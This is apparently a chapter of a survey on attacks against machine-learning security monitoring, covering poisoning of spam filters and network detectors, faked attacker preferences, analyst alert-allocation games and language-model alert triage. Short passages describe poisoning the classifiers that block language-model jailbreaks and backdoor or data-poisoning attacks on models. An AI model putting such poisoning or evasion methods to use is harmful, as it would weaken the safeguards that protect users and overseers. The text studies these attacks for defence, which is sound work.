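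Dey, Velay and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial vs behavioural-based defensive AI with joint, continual and active learning*, propose using analysts' feedback to counter this kind of gradual poisoning, which they call frog-boiling. In their design for monitoring computer users, analysts sort alerts into real attacks, false positives, and risky but authorised behaviour. The system drops new alerts that are similar to past false positives. This saves analysts time, but an intruder could exploit it by first triggering harmless alerts that resemble the planned attack. As analysts correctly marked these as false positives, the system would become more likely to drop the alert for the real attack.

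### A spam filter that learns to distrust ordinary words

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. The filter gives each word a score between 0 and 1:

score = (share of spam containing the word) / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it).

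It moves the scores of rare words towards a fixed starting value, combines the most informative scores in a message and labels the message as legitimate, unsure or spam.

The attacker sends spam that contains a whole dictionary. Nelson and colleagues assume that he can't influence the labels, so the filter trains on these messages correctly labeled as spam. This raises the spam scores of ordinary words. If "meeting" appears in 100 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5 of 5,000 spam messages, its spam score is about 0.05. After 101 dictionary messages, it appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.51.

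In tests, Nelson and colleagues added such messages to 10,000 training emails, half of them spam. When the attack messages contained 90,000 common words from online discussion groups and made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Users would probably turn off such a filter, letting all the spammer's advertisements through. But the attack messages were so long that, at 2% of the training set, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. A length limit would have made the attack much harder.

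A second attack blocks one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words he expects in the bid. With 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the target messages. The test had only 20 targets, but this attack is more worrying than the dictionary attack because it needs no strange-looking messages and affects little other mail.

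SpamBayes learned only from word counts, and large email providers now combine many defences, but newer classifiers have a similar weakness. Recent experiments tested classifiers that block jailbreaks (attempts to get around a language model's safety rules) and learn quickly from new examples of them. The attacker could alter only the malicious examples and poisoned 1% of the training data. One attack made classifiers flag up to 100% of harmless requests. Another reversed the red herring attack by leaving a certain concept out of the malicious examples. The classifier then associated the concept with harmless requests and missed up to 96% of jailbreaks that contained it.

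### Poisoning a network monitor

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector that monitors traffic on all the links of a large network. It uses principal component analysis to find the main patterns in how traffic varies, and flags traffic that those patterns don't explain. One of AI2's three outlier detectors works in much the same way.

The main patterns are the directions in which the data vary most, so an attacker can create one. While the detector is collecting training data, he sends extra traffic of irregular volume, called chaff, along the route he plans to attack. The detector learns that traffic on this route varies a lot, so when he later floods the route to make a service unavailable, the flood fits a learned pattern.

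The group's early tests used traffic measurements from 54 links, taken every five minutes. The detector missed 4% of floods when trained on clean data. Chaff that added an average of 4% to traffic on the affected links doubled the miss rate, and a 10% addition raised it to 24%. An attacker who started with very little chaff and increased traffic by only 5% a week had a 50% chance of escaping detection after three weeks. A monitor that looked only for sudden changes from week to week could easily miss such a gradual increase.

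The defence in *Antidote* replaces the ordinary calculation with a robust one, which a small number of extreme values can't distort much. The median is a simple example. If 1,000 measurements average 10 and an attacker adds 50 measurements of 1,000, the average rises to 57 but the median hardly moves. Statisticians call the smallest share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far its breakdown point, which is 50% for the median and practically zero for the average.

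The robust detector withstood the poisoning and kept a significantly lower false positive rate than the original detector. Barreno and colleagues warn that defences against the worst case usually make a method somewhat less effective on average. Robust methods also help less against the edge points in the first example, because those points are not extreme.

### False labels and false reports

Suppose a spammer's message reaches 10,000 customers of an email provider and 2% of them, or 200, report it as spam. He also sends it to 500 accounts of his own and marks it as "not spam" in each. If the filter learns from the majority of reports, it learns that the message is harmless.

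The provider can weight each report by the account's record. If a report from a new account counts for a tenth of one from a trusted account, the 500 false reports count as 50, and the customers' reports outweigh them. The spammer would then have to build up a good record first by reporting other people's spam honestly, which improves the filter. He could also buy or steal old accounts, and the provider could probably best counter that by having trained staff check a sample of heavily disputed messages.

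There is a limit to what any learning method can do about false labels. Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 proof by Kearns and Li that an attacker with complete control over a share β of the training examples can, in general, prevent a learner from reliably achieving an error rate of β/(1 − β) or less. If he controls 1% of the examples, no method can guarantee an error rate below about 1%. That would be acceptable in many fields, but the organisation with a million events a day could handle false alarms on only about 0.01% of harmless events. The proof describes the worst case, and a particular filter may do much better against a particular attacker.

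### Attacks on the choice of events to label

Active learning gives the attacker another opportunity because the data influences which events analysts label. Miller and colleagues pointed out such weaknesses in 2014, a year before their study of malware reviewers.

Suppose an app store receives 4,000 apps a month from honest developers, analysts label 200 of them, and an attacker submits another 100. If the analysts choose at random, they will label about five of his apps. If they label the apps with the most uncertain scores, and he has designed his to score close to 0.5, they may label all 100. His apps would then receive half of the new labels, though they make up only 2.4% of submissions. Even if every label is correct, he can benefit by submitting harmless apps that share features with the malware he plans to release, because each correct verdict will make those features look safer.

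An attacker can also exploit selection bias by designing malware that scores as clearly harmless, so that uncertainty sampling never sends it to an analyst. If unreviewed files enter the training data as harmless, each one slightly poisons the next model. The attacker may instead only want to waste the analysts' time, which is a form of flooding.

By 2026, many malware detection systems used a separate drift detector to find unfamiliar files, either to reject doubtful predictions or to choose training examples. An attacker then has to deceive two models that work differently, which is harder. Most research on evasion and poisoning has tested attacks only on the classifier, so there is little evidence on how much harder.

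A defender can reduce the attacker's influence by randomly choosing some of the events that analysts label, as Google does within groups of advertisements, and by limiting how many events from one developer or network enter the labelled set. Both measures reduce efficiency somewhat. The model learns less from random events, and a limit per developer helps only if the attacker can't easily pose as many developers.

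### Limiting the attacker's share

Barreno and colleagues describe poisoning as a game in which the defender first chooses a learning procedure. The attacker, who may know that procedure, then chooses how to corrupt the training data and which attacks to send afterwards. As in a Stackelberg game, the defender should choose the procedure that does best after the attacker responds.

The best understood choice is to limit the attacker's share of the training data. Kloft and Laskov analyse this for a detector with a fixed window. Suppose a share ν of the accepted points comes from the attacker and the rest are legitimate. Each of his points pushes the average forward by a fixed amount. The legitimate points are still centred on the original average, so they pull it back, and the pull grows with the distance it has moved. The two forces balance when the average has moved by

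ν/(1 − ν) × r.

The attacker can't expect to move it further than this, however long he continues. With 5% of the points he can move it by 0.05r, with 20% by 0.25r, and with 50% by r. This is a much stronger guarantee than the 1,718 points in the first example, which only measure how long the attack takes.

For the 20 web attacks, the formula predicts that poisoning needs a minimum of 5.5% to 15.2% of traffic, depending on the attack. Simulations with real requests closely matched these predictions. For the attack with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, poisoning succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%. For the attack with a minimum of 5.5%, it succeeded at 6% and failed at 4.5%.

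How hard these shares are to reach depends on how busy the server is. On a site with a million legitimate requests a day, an attacker would need about 58,000 requests a day to make up 5.5% of the traffic, and the defender would have a good chance of noticing. On an internal server with 500 legitimate requests a day, the attacker would need only 29.

The formula assumes that the detector accepts all legitimate points. Once the average has moved far enough, some of them fall outside the accepted region, and the attacker's share of the accepted points grows. Kloft and Laskov therefore add an alarm on the false positive rate. If the detector rejects more than a set proportion of legitimate points, it stops learning and returns to an earlier safe state. In their data, 0.5% was a workable limit. With this limit, an attacker who sends 5% of the points could move the average by at most 0.058r, compared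 with the 0.053r that the formula gives.

To measure the false positive rate reliably, the system has to hold new data back, perhaps for 24 hours, before learning from it. It also needs analysts' verdicts to know which rejected points were legitimate. An attacker who can't poison the detector may instead set off the alarm repeatedly, so that the detector stops learning and fails to keep up with ordinary drift.

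These proofs cover only one very simple kind of detector. For language models, findings differ on whether the attacker's share of the data is the right quantity to limit. Some earlier work found that the number of poisoned examples determined the result, in which case adding more clean data doesn't help the defender. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports an attack for which the share mattered instead, since 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000.

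### Trusted data, voting and delay

A defender with some data known to be clean can test each new example before learning from it. Nelson and colleagues proposed this for spam filtering, and Barreno and colleagues refined it. The system trains one small filter with the new message and one without it, then compares them on a quiz set of messages with known labels. It repeats this with several small training sets and rejects the message if adding it lowers accuracy by an unusual amount.

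In tests with inboxes of about 1,000 messages, the defence rejected every dictionary message. Under the attack with words from discussion groups, the filter recognised only 47% of legitimate mail without the defence and 95% with it, compared with 97% when there was no attack and no defence. The defence also rejected about 3% of ordinary messages, but surprisingly the filter caught more spam without them, 87% instead of 80%.

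The defence worked poorly against attacks meant to block a single expected message. It rejected only a quarter of the attacker's messages even when he knew every word of the target, since the quiz set contained nothing like the target. It also made training about a hundred times slower, and it may reject the first examples of a new kind of spam because they confuse the old filter.

Poisoning that leaves a classifier's overall accuracy intact is hard to detect this way. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, describe backdoor attacks, in which a classifier learns to give an answer the attacker has chosen whenever a certain pattern is present and otherwise behaves normally. A malware author could upload harmless programs containing an unusual piece of text, wait for the detector to learn that this text is a sign of safety, and then put it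 in the malware. Researchers have since designed poison that leaves accuracy normal on both training and validation data but makes the finished model much easier to evade. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis also note that the defender may have no data that is certain to be clean. This happens when an organisation switches on a detector after an intruder has arrived.

Another approach gives a certified bound, a proof that fewer than a certain number of poisoned examples cannot change a decision. Suppose the defender divides the training data into 100 parts by a fixed rule, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote of their predictions. One poisoned example can affect only one model. If 80 models classify a file as malicious and 20 as harmless, the attacker needs at least 30 poisoned examples to force a tie, whatever they contain. However, each model learns from very little data. A team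 with 300 confirmed attacks could give each model only three.

Delayed retraining gives analysts and antivirus companies time to recognise poison before the detector learns from it. It also lowers recall, as late labels did in the 2015 malware study by Miller and colleagues. An attacker who knows how long the delay is can start earlier, so delayed retraining works best alongside checks that are likely to find the poison during that time.

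Such checks are another inspection game. Suppose the attacker in the first example gains V if the poisoning succeeds and loses L if analysts discover it. If analysts check 0.1% of points and recognize every poisoned point they check, he gains on average by trying when V is more than 4.6 times L. At 0.25%, V would have to be more than about 73 times L. A small increase in checking has such a large effect because the attacker needs all 1,718 of his points to go unnoticed. But if he can abandon a discovered attempt and start again under another name, L is close to zero and no realistic rate of checking will deter him.

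### Faking preferences

A defender who doesn't know an attacker's payoffs can try to learn them from his behaviour. In a Stackelberg security game, she commits to one strategy after another, observes how the attacker responds to each, and infers his payoffs. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows that an attacker can exploit this learning process.

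In their example, one guard protects two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A and 1 from one on B, and nothing if he fails. If the defender knows this, she guards A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. Either target is then worth 3/4 to the attacker on average, and the defender can expect to lose 1/4. (If he is indifferent, the standard model assumes that he chooses the target that is better for her.)

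Suppose the attacker behaves throughout the learning period as if A were worth only 1 to him. The defender concludes that both targets are equally attractive and guards each half the time. The attacker then attacks A, which fits his pretence, and gains 3/2 on average. The defender's expected loss doubles to 1/2.

Gan and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. The attacker's best pretence is one that leads the defender to choose her maximin strategy, the one that does best against the worst possible attacker. He can often do this by pretending that his gains equal her losses. She could have calculated that strategy without observing him, so learning from his behaviour gained her nothing.

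Their remedy is for the defender to commit to a policy, a rule for how she will respond to each set of preferences she might learn. Suppose that whenever the learned preferences call for guarding each target half the time, she guards B only 49% of the time. An attacker who really valued the targets equally would now attack B. The pretender has to do the same or give himself away, and he gains only 0.51, less than the 0.75 he would get by behaving honestly. The defender would lose almost nothing against an attacker who really did value both targets equally.

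Gan and colleagues score a policy by dividing the defender's payoff by what she would have got from an honest attacker, and taking the lowest ratio over all attacker types. If a prevented attack is worth 1 and a successful one 0, the defender in the example gets 1/2 instead of 3/4, a ratio of 0.67. For a finite list of attacker types, they give an efficient method for finding the best policy, under which every type does best by behaving honestly. If the list is infinite or unknown, they suggest a simpler policy that leaves the attacker unsure which of several equally good targets he will be steered towards, so he can't count on getting the one he wants.

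They tested these policies on random games with up to 100 types of attacker. Ignoring manipulation did little harm when the types were completely random. When the possible types always included an attacker whose gains mirrored the defender's losses, ignoring manipulation was much worse than the best policy. That policy sometimes did almost as well as if the attacker had been honest. Real attackers often want what the defender most wants to protect, so the second case is probably more realistic.

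The model assumes that the attacker never drops his pretence and that neither side loses anything during the learning period. Pretending also has to be profitable in itself. In the earlier spam example, a strong spammer who wanted the provider to keep its threshold at 5.5 would have to act like a weak one by leaving his messages unchanged and letting the filter block them. He would gain nothing until he stopped pretending, and users' complaints would then soon reveal him. Faked preferences are therefore most dangerous when the same attacker returns many times and can profit while he pretends. An intruder who expects to attack an organisation only once has little reason to pretend.

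## Games over analysts' limited time

An analyst who can open only some of the alerts has much the same problem as a guard who can protect only one of two targets. Suppose a security team watches a payroll server and a web server. Each server raises 100 alerts a day, and the team has time to investigate 100 of the 200. The team loses 10 if it misses an attack on the payroll server and 4 if it misses one on the web server. An attacker picks one server, his attack accounts for one of its 100 alerts, and the analysts recognise any attack they investigate.

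| Alerts investigated | Loss if he attacks payroll | Loss if he attacks the web server | Loss if he knows the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 payroll | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 50 payroll, 50 web | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 71 payroll, 29 web | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

If the team investigates a share x of the payroll alerts and 1 − x of the web alerts, the expected loss from an attack is 10(1 − x) on the payroll server and 4x on the web server. These are equal at x = 10/14, or about 71%, where the attacker gains nothing by choosing one server over the other. The analysts must also pick alerts at random within each server. If they always opened the first 71 payroll alerts of the day, the attacker would wait until the evening.

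Many teams start with the highest-priority alerts, as in the first row of the table. Schlenker, Xu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings* that an attacker who learns of such a policy can evade detection indefinitely by attacking only less valuable systems.

### The cyber-alert allocation game

Schlenker and colleagues built a model of this choice for many systems and a team of analysts with different skills. They developed the scenario with experts from the US Air Force, whose systems raise millions of alerts a day and still leave thousands to investigate after automatic screening. The model has three main parts:

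- **Alert categories.** A category c combines a system with a severity level, such as "high alerts from headquarters". Analysts can't tell the alerts in a category apart, so each has the same chance of investigation. Both sides know the number of alerts in the category, N(c), from past averages.
- **Attack methods.** Method m, such as malware or denial of service, raises an alert of severity a with probability β(m, a). In one example, a denial-of-service attack raises a high alert with probability 0.8, a medium one with 0.15 and a low one with 0.05.
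- **Analysts.** Analyst r needs a share T(r, a) of a shift to resolve an alert of severity a, and has a skill E(r, m) at recognising attacks of method m.

The defender chooses n(c, r), the average number of alerts in category c that analyst r investigates per shift. An attack by method m that raises an alert in category c is then detected with probability

x(c, m) = Σ over analysts of E(r, m) × n(c, r) / N(c).

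For example, suppose a category has 20 alerts. One analyst investigates 5 of them and recognises 90% of attacks, and another investigates 10 and recognises 60%. The detection probability is (4.5 + 6)/20, or about 53%.

The attacker chooses a system and a method. If the defender's payoff is D(c) for a detected attack and U(c) for a missed one, the defender can expect

Σ over severities of β(m, a) × [x(c, m) D(c) + (1 − x(c, m)) U(c)].

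The game is zero-sum, so the attacker picks the system and method that make this lowest. The defender's problem is to maximise a number v subject to these limits:

- v is no higher than the defender's expected payoff for any system and method;
- Σ over categories of T(r, a) × n(c, r) ≤ 1 for each analyst, so nobody works more than one shift;
- Σ over analysts of n(c, r) ≤ N(c) for each category, and no n(c, r) is negative.

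This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. The defender commits first in the model, but in a zero-sum game the defender's best strategy is the same if both sides move at once.

### Schedules that nobody can work

The solution to the linear program is a set of averages, and sometimes no real schedule produces them. Suppose a category has three alerts and an analyst needs 0.4 of a shift for each. The program may assign her 2.5 alerts per shift, which gives a detection probability of 83% if she never makes mistakes. But she can finish at most two alerts in a shift, so no mixture of shifts can average 2.5, and the highest detection probability she can reach is 67%.

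Schlenker and colleagues call such averages non-implementable. They prove that finding the best schedule that analysts can actually work is NP-hard, even with a single analyst. The problem is hard because alerts take different amounts of time, which makes fitting them into a shift a packing problem. An efficient method exists if an analyst takes equally long over every type of alert. The original linear program is also reliable when the time each alert takes divides evenly into a shift, provided each category has enough alerts.

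*Towards a Game-theoretic Framework for Intelligent Cyber-security Alert Allocation* (2017), a workshop version of the paper, shows that rounding the times up to such fractions as a shortcut can reduce the defender's payoff to as little as half of the best possible. Suppose one alert takes slightly more than half a shift and another slightly less, so that together they fill the shift exactly. If the team rounds the longer one up to a full shift, it has no time left for the other.

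The solution replaces each analyst's time limit with whole-number quotas. An analyst who needs a full shift for a high alert and half a shift for a medium one might have a quota of one high alert, or of two medium ones. With these quotas, the averages from the linear program can always be achieved by choosing at random among real schedules. The search for the best quotas fixes them for one analyst at a time and drops any partial choice whose best possible result is worse than one already found. A faster version tries only quotas close to the original averages. The team can also switch at random among several sets of quotas, which gives it more options than any single set.

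With five analysts, the full search examined about 6,500 combinations. The faster search examined about 41 and lost less than 1% in quality. Schlenker and colleagues compared the game-based schedule with two simpler policies in games with 20 systems, five attack methods, ten analysts and four severity levels. The game-based schedule had an average payoff of −7.52, against −9.09 for a greedy policy that investigated the most severe alerts from the most critical systems first, and −9.65 for random assignment.

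Schlenker and colleagues drew the loss from each missed attack at random between 1 and 10, so the 17% improvement over the greedy policy doesn't measure how much the Air Force would gain. A payoff of −7.52 means the attacker usually got through. The comparison assumes that he finds the weakest point of every policy, which especially hurts predictable ones. Schlenker and colleagues acknowledge that real investigation times are uncertain, that some attacks raise alerts of unknown types, and that in practice uninvestigated alerts carry over to the next shift.

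### Analysts who are still busy

An investigation that takes six hours leaves an analyst unavailable for the next five rounds of an hourly game. Dunstatter, Guirguis and Tahsini (2018), in *Allocating Security Analysts to Cyber Alerts Using Markov Games*, therefore model a series of games in which each round affects the next. Both sides see the state of the game, which consists of how many hours of work each analyst has left and how much of the budget the attacker still has.

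In their simulations, the defender has five equally skilled analysts. High-severity alerts take six hours, medium three and low one. The defender loses 100, 20 or 5 for a missed attack, depending on the severity of its alert, and gains the same amount for a caught one. The attacker spends 8, 4 or 2 units of his budget on each attack. The budget represents the risk of exposure he is willing to take, and in one version of the game he regains a unit for every round he does nothing.

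The value of a state s to the defender is

V(s) = max over defender strategies of min over attacker actions of the expected value of [payoff now + δ V(next state)],

where δ, set to 0.99, makes later payoffs count slightly less. Dunstatter and colleagues start with the immediate payoffs and recalculate the values again and again until they stop changing. Each state's value then includes the danger that a large attack will arrive while everyone is busy.

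In another version, the game lasts ten rounds and the attacker's budget of 24 is never topped up. The table shows the defender's average payoff over 500 simulated games.

| Defender's policy | Attacker plans ahead | Greedy attacker | Random attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | −72 | −49 | −47 |
| Plays each hour as a separate game | −127 | 18 | 0 |
| Greedy | −185 | 127 | 25 |
| Random | −123 | −21 | −34 |

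Planning ahead limits the worst loss to 72, but it does worse than a greedy defense against a weak opponent. A greedy attacker always attacks through the highest alert category available, which is where a greedy defender looks. In the other, 100-round version, planning ahead gave the best result against every attacker.

The best policy often keeps some analysts free in case the next hour is worse. Dunstatter and colleagues admit that a real team would want everyone working, and they suggest treating the policy as a minimum and giving the spare analysts work they can drop at short notice. The number of states also grows quickly. Even with five analysts, the ten-round game has 665,280 combinations of state and incoming alerts. *Solving Cyber-Alert Allocation Markov Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dunstatter, 2019) used neural networks to approximate the values in much larger games.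 The resulting policies still beat random allocation and planning one round at a time.

### Learning which alerts to read

*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that both sides know in advance how many false alerts will arrive. In its game, the defender sees the number of waiting alerts of each type before deciding how many to investigate. The attacker knows the defender's randomised policy and sees the waiting alerts and past investigations, but can't predict the policy's next random choice. The attacker may launch several attacks at once, within a budget.

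If an attack raises S(t) of the N(t) waiting alerts of type t, and analysts investigate k(t) of them at random, the probability that they miss it is

product over types of C(N(t) − S(t), k(t)) / C(N(t), k(t)),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Finding any one of the attack's alerts is enough to expose it.

Their data show that a fixed order can miss an attack. Suricata, a free intrusion detection system, assigns each alert type a fixed priority. In the test, its top-priority types raised about 48,000 false alerts every half hour, so a team that could investigate 1,000 would never reach the second priority. A password-guessing attack raised 1,230 alerts, all of a second-priority type that also had about 7,200 false alerts. The attack would always succeed under Suricata's order, but analysts who opened just ten alerts of that type at random would catch it 79% of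 the time.

There are far too many possible policies to list, so Tong and colleagues build up a small collection of good ones:

1. Start with a simple policy for each side, such as dividing the budget evenly.
2. Find the equilibrium of the game in which each side can use only the policies in its collection.
3. Train a neural network for each side, by trial and error, to do as well as possible against the other side's equilibrium mixture.
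4. Add the two new policies to the collections and repeat from step 2 until neither side gains by adding another.

This usually took fewer than 15 rounds. Because the networks find only approximate best responses, the result is an approximate equilibrium.

On the intrusion data, the method did about 50% better than dividing investigations evenly among alert types, which in turn did much better than following Suricata's priorities. On card fraud, its losses were typically at least 25% lower than those of the alternatives, which included two earlier alert games. In those games, the defender sets priorities before any alerts arrive and plans for only one period. The fraud test used the same card payments as Roussillon and Loiseau's test.

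The intrusion test involves far more investigations than a small human team could do. Tong and colleagues recorded alerts from a network with ten ordinary desktops and multiplied the number of false alerts by 100. At Erbacher's rate of 12 alerts per analyst per hour, investigating 1,000 alerts every half hour would take about 167 people. The fraud test, with 10 to 30 investigations per half hour, is closer to what a small team could do.

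*SAC-AP* (2022) uses a different learning algorithm in step 3 and reports losses up to 30% lower than those of the original method.

### Audits and punishment

Security teams sometimes investigate their own colleagues. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) describes a hospital that wants to stop employees from looking at patients' records without a good reason. The hospital can punish an employee it catches, unlike an outside intruder, so the defender in the model chooses a punishment x between 0 and 1 as well as the probability p(i) of auditing each target i.

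If an employee's violation at target i is worth A(i) to him when the hospital audits it and B(i) when it doesn't, his expected payoff is

p(i) × (A(i) − x) + (1 − p(i)) × B(i).

Suppose an employee gains 0.25 from a violation that isn't audited and loses x, the punishment, for one that is. To deter him, the hospital has to audit half of all accesses if x = 0.25, but only a fifth if x = 1. However, the punishment level also reduces the hospital's payoff by a × x, whether or not anyone breaks the rules, because fear of punishment makes for a worse workplace.

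The hospital commits first, and each side has its own payoffs, so the game isn't zero-sum. It is harder to solve than an ordinary security game because the unknowns x and p(i) are multiplied together. For any fixed x, the problem becomes a linear program. But the best payoff can rise and fall several times as x increases, so a search that only moves toward higher payoffs may stop before it finds the highest one. Blocki and colleagues found a method that gets as close to the best solution as the user wants in a reasonable time.

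Their first model allows only one audit at a time. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) adds several auditors, each of whom can check only certain targets, such as a manager who reviews her own staff. The method remains efficient if the targets fall into a few types or each auditor's area overlaps little with the others'. With 200 targets and 100 auditors, simplifying the problem cut the computing time from 234 minutes to 81. These tests used random payoffs.

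Tong and colleagues argue that audit games don't suit alert queues, because the attacker in an audit game knows the exact list of targets before he acts, but nobody can predict which false alerts will arrive. A log of record accesses fits an audit game better, although an employee still can't know exactly which other accesses will be in it.

### Flooding the queue

The attacker can also add harmless alerts to the queue. Suppose he first triggers 100 of them on the payroll server in the opening example. If the team keeps to its plan and opens 71 payroll alerts, its chance of finding the real one drops to about 36%, and its expected loss rises from 2.9 to about 6.5. Its best response is to use all 100 investigations on payroll, but it would still lose 5 on average.

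Schlenker and colleagues' schedule would not account for such a flood, because it relies on past averages. Tong and colleagues' policy could respond, since the defender counts the alerts first. But in their experiments, every alert the attacker causes can expose one of his attacks, so causing more alerts is risky for him. Decoys that reveal nothing when investigated would serve him better.

*Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) studies floods of decoy attacks, called feints. In one example, an intruder at a nuclear power plant repeatedly tries to log in to a database with wrong passwords while slowly changing the reactor's temperature. The login alerts keep the operators from noticing the warnings from the temperature sensors.

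Hiding some alerts can increase the number an operator fully investigates, because interruptions also waste attention. Suppose an alert needs five minutes of uninterrupted work, alerts arrive at random every two minutes on average, and an operator who sees a new one abandons the old one for good. Only 8% of alerts get a full investigation. If software hides a random 60% of them, the operator finishes 15% of all alerts. Hiding 80% lowers this to 12%, because the operator has too little to do. If alerts arrived only every five minutes on average, hiding any of them at random would reduce the number finished.

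Huang and Zhu, using a much more detailed model, similarly find that risk is lowest with some deliberate inattention. Their later system, described in *RADAMS* (2021), learns which categories of alert to make less noticeable, taking into account the operator's expertise and stress. In simulations it reduced the risk from feints by up to 20%. They also describe an "attacker's dilemma", in which the most destructive floods cost the attacker more than he can bear.

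An attacker who discovers which categories the software plays down can hide his real attack there. As in the payroll example, this suggests that the software should choose those categories partly at random. Where a missed alert could cause a disaster, as at a reactor, operators may refuse to let software hide anything.

### What the attacker knows and wants

Dunstatter and colleagues mention that attackers can learn about a team's policy by launching test attacks and seeing how quickly analysts respond. If attackers know nothing about the policy, choosing alerts at random can be a poor choice. Suppose half of the attacks in the opening example hit each server regardless of what the team does. Investigating only payroll alerts would then lose 2 per attack on average, compared with 2.9 for the random policy. The random policy is better only if more than 71% of attacks hit the web server, so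 it is mainly useful as protection against attackers who adapt.

Tong and colleagues' method still beat the alternatives on intrusion data when attackers didn't adapt. On card fraud data, an earlier alert game did 8% to 13% better than their method against a greedy attacker, but a rational attacker could raise that game's losses by nearly 18%. Their method was also fairly robust to a wrong estimate of the attacker's budget, which raised its losses by about 5% on intrusion data and less than 10% on fraud data.

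The zero-sum assumption is safer than it looks. In the opening example, investigating 71% of payroll alerts and 29% of web alerts limits the team's loss to 2.9 whatever the attacker wants, as long as the team has estimated its own losses correctly. Suppose the attacker values the web server at 10 and the payroll server at 2. A team that knew this could investigate 17% of payroll alerts and 83% of web alerts. The attacker would still find the web server at least as attractive, and the team's loss would fall to about 0.7. But if the team were wrong about his preferences and he attacked payroll, it would lose 8.3. Since attackers can fake their preferences, a team without good evidence about those preferences should probably choose the zero-sum policy.

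The least realistic assumption is that analysts recognise every attack they investigate. If they recognised 80%, the original mixture would lose 4.3 instead of 2.9. The best mixture would then shift investigations towards the more valuable server, with 82 payroll alerts and 18 web alerts, for a loss of 3.4. Schlenker and colleagues' model can account for this through the skill values E(r, m), if a team can measure them.

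Tong and colleagues do not allow for analysts' errors, which would affect their results more. Each of the 1,230 password-guessing alerts may look like an ordinary forgotten password. If an analyst who opened one had only a 10% chance of recognising the attack, ten investigations would catch it 14% of the time instead of 79%.

### Evidence from working teams

Schlenker, Dunstatter, Tong and their colleagues all tested their methods in simulation, and none reports that a security team has used one. The patrol software at Los Angeles airport shows that organisations will follow randomised schedules. But a patrol covers a short list of known places, whereas an alert queue changes every minute and consists mostly of false alarms.

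The test closest to a real operations centre, in *PCAM* (Chen, Duncklee and colleagues, 2022), did not include a strategic attacker. It used 44 days of alerts from Dartmouth College, 8.1 million in all, of which the college's analysts judged 0.27% to be real. The program schedules analysts' shifts and breaks to match the times when real alerts usually arrive, and a classifier then picks the alerts that analysts see. In a replay of six further days, every real alert reached an analyst. However, the schedule assumed 22 analysts by day and 13 by night, far more than the nine people at the Illinois centre, and analysts may still misjudge the alerts they see.

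They also tested what would happen if real alerts came at unusual times, as they might if attackers learned when analysts take their breaks. When they moved the usual pattern by half an hour to six hours, the day schedule left 43% of real alerts without an analyst. A schedule designed for such changes left only 2%. However, they tested it on the same kinds of changes it was designed for, and a real attacker could choose others.

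## Language models that triage alerts

Scheduling and game-theoretic methods determine which alerts analysts open, but the analysts still have to investigate each one. In some systems, alerts now go first to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to read and write ordinary language. When the detector raises an alert, the model gathers evidence and gives a verdict, usually with a confidence between 0 and 1. The system then closes the alert or passes it to an analyst.

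*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes an alert about a login to a mail account. A language model searched the logs and found seven successful logins in three minutes, all from one address inside the network. It concluded, with a confidence of 0.95, that a script was using a valid account to break in. A second model, which was given only the evidence, objected that there were no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same traces. A third model accepted the objection and closed the alert, which was harmless.

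Unlike an ordinary classifier, a language model with search tools, known as an agent, chooses what to look up next. This helps with benign triggers, because the agent can check who owns a machine or what else the machine did that day. But the agent may search in the wrong place, find nothing and close the alert.

### Turning analysts' verdicts into written rules

A team can use analysts' verdicts to train the model further on labelled alerts, as in classical active learning. It can also store past cases and add the most similar ones to the model's instructions when a new alert arrives. Ndichu and colleagues list this technique, retrieval-augmented generation, among the ways to support analysts. Retrieval puts a new verdict to use immediately, but it also brings back a wrong verdict with every similar alert. A team can also give the model written rules, which are easier to check because an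 analyst can read and correct them.

Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, describe a system from the Chinese technology company Baidu in which a language model writes the rules:

1. The model reads 100 past alerts with the analysts' verdicts and writes a first rule file.
2. The model judges the alerts using this file. The system picks five at a time for correction, starting with missed attacks and then harmless alerts that the model passed on.
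3. The model rewrites the rules to fix these errors, up to three times for each group of five. The system drops a rewrite that catches fewer of the group's attacks.
4. The system tests promising versions on all 100 alerts.
5. After 1,000 test judgements, the system adopts the version that closes the most harmless alerts without missing a single attack among the 100. If no version manages this, all alerts go to analysts.

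In one run, the 100 alerts concerned programs that tried to read stored Windows passwords, and eight were attacks. The first rule file caught all eight but also forwarded 44 of the 92 harmless alerts. Adding an exception for trusted software cut the harmless alerts forwarded to 12 but missed two attacks. The final version caught all eight attacks and forwarded nine harmless alerts. The system rejected a version with higher overall accuracy because that version missed one attack.

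Chen, Long and Wang tested the rules on later alerts from a large company's operations centre, 150 of each of four kinds. The last column of the table is calculated from the accuracy they report.

| Kind of alert | Attacks among the 150 | Attacks passed on | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 66 | 100% | 34% |
| Suspicious programs | 60 | 81% | 76% |
| Access to stored passwords | 19 | 100% | 47% |
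| Contact with attackers' servers | 5 | 100% | 98% |

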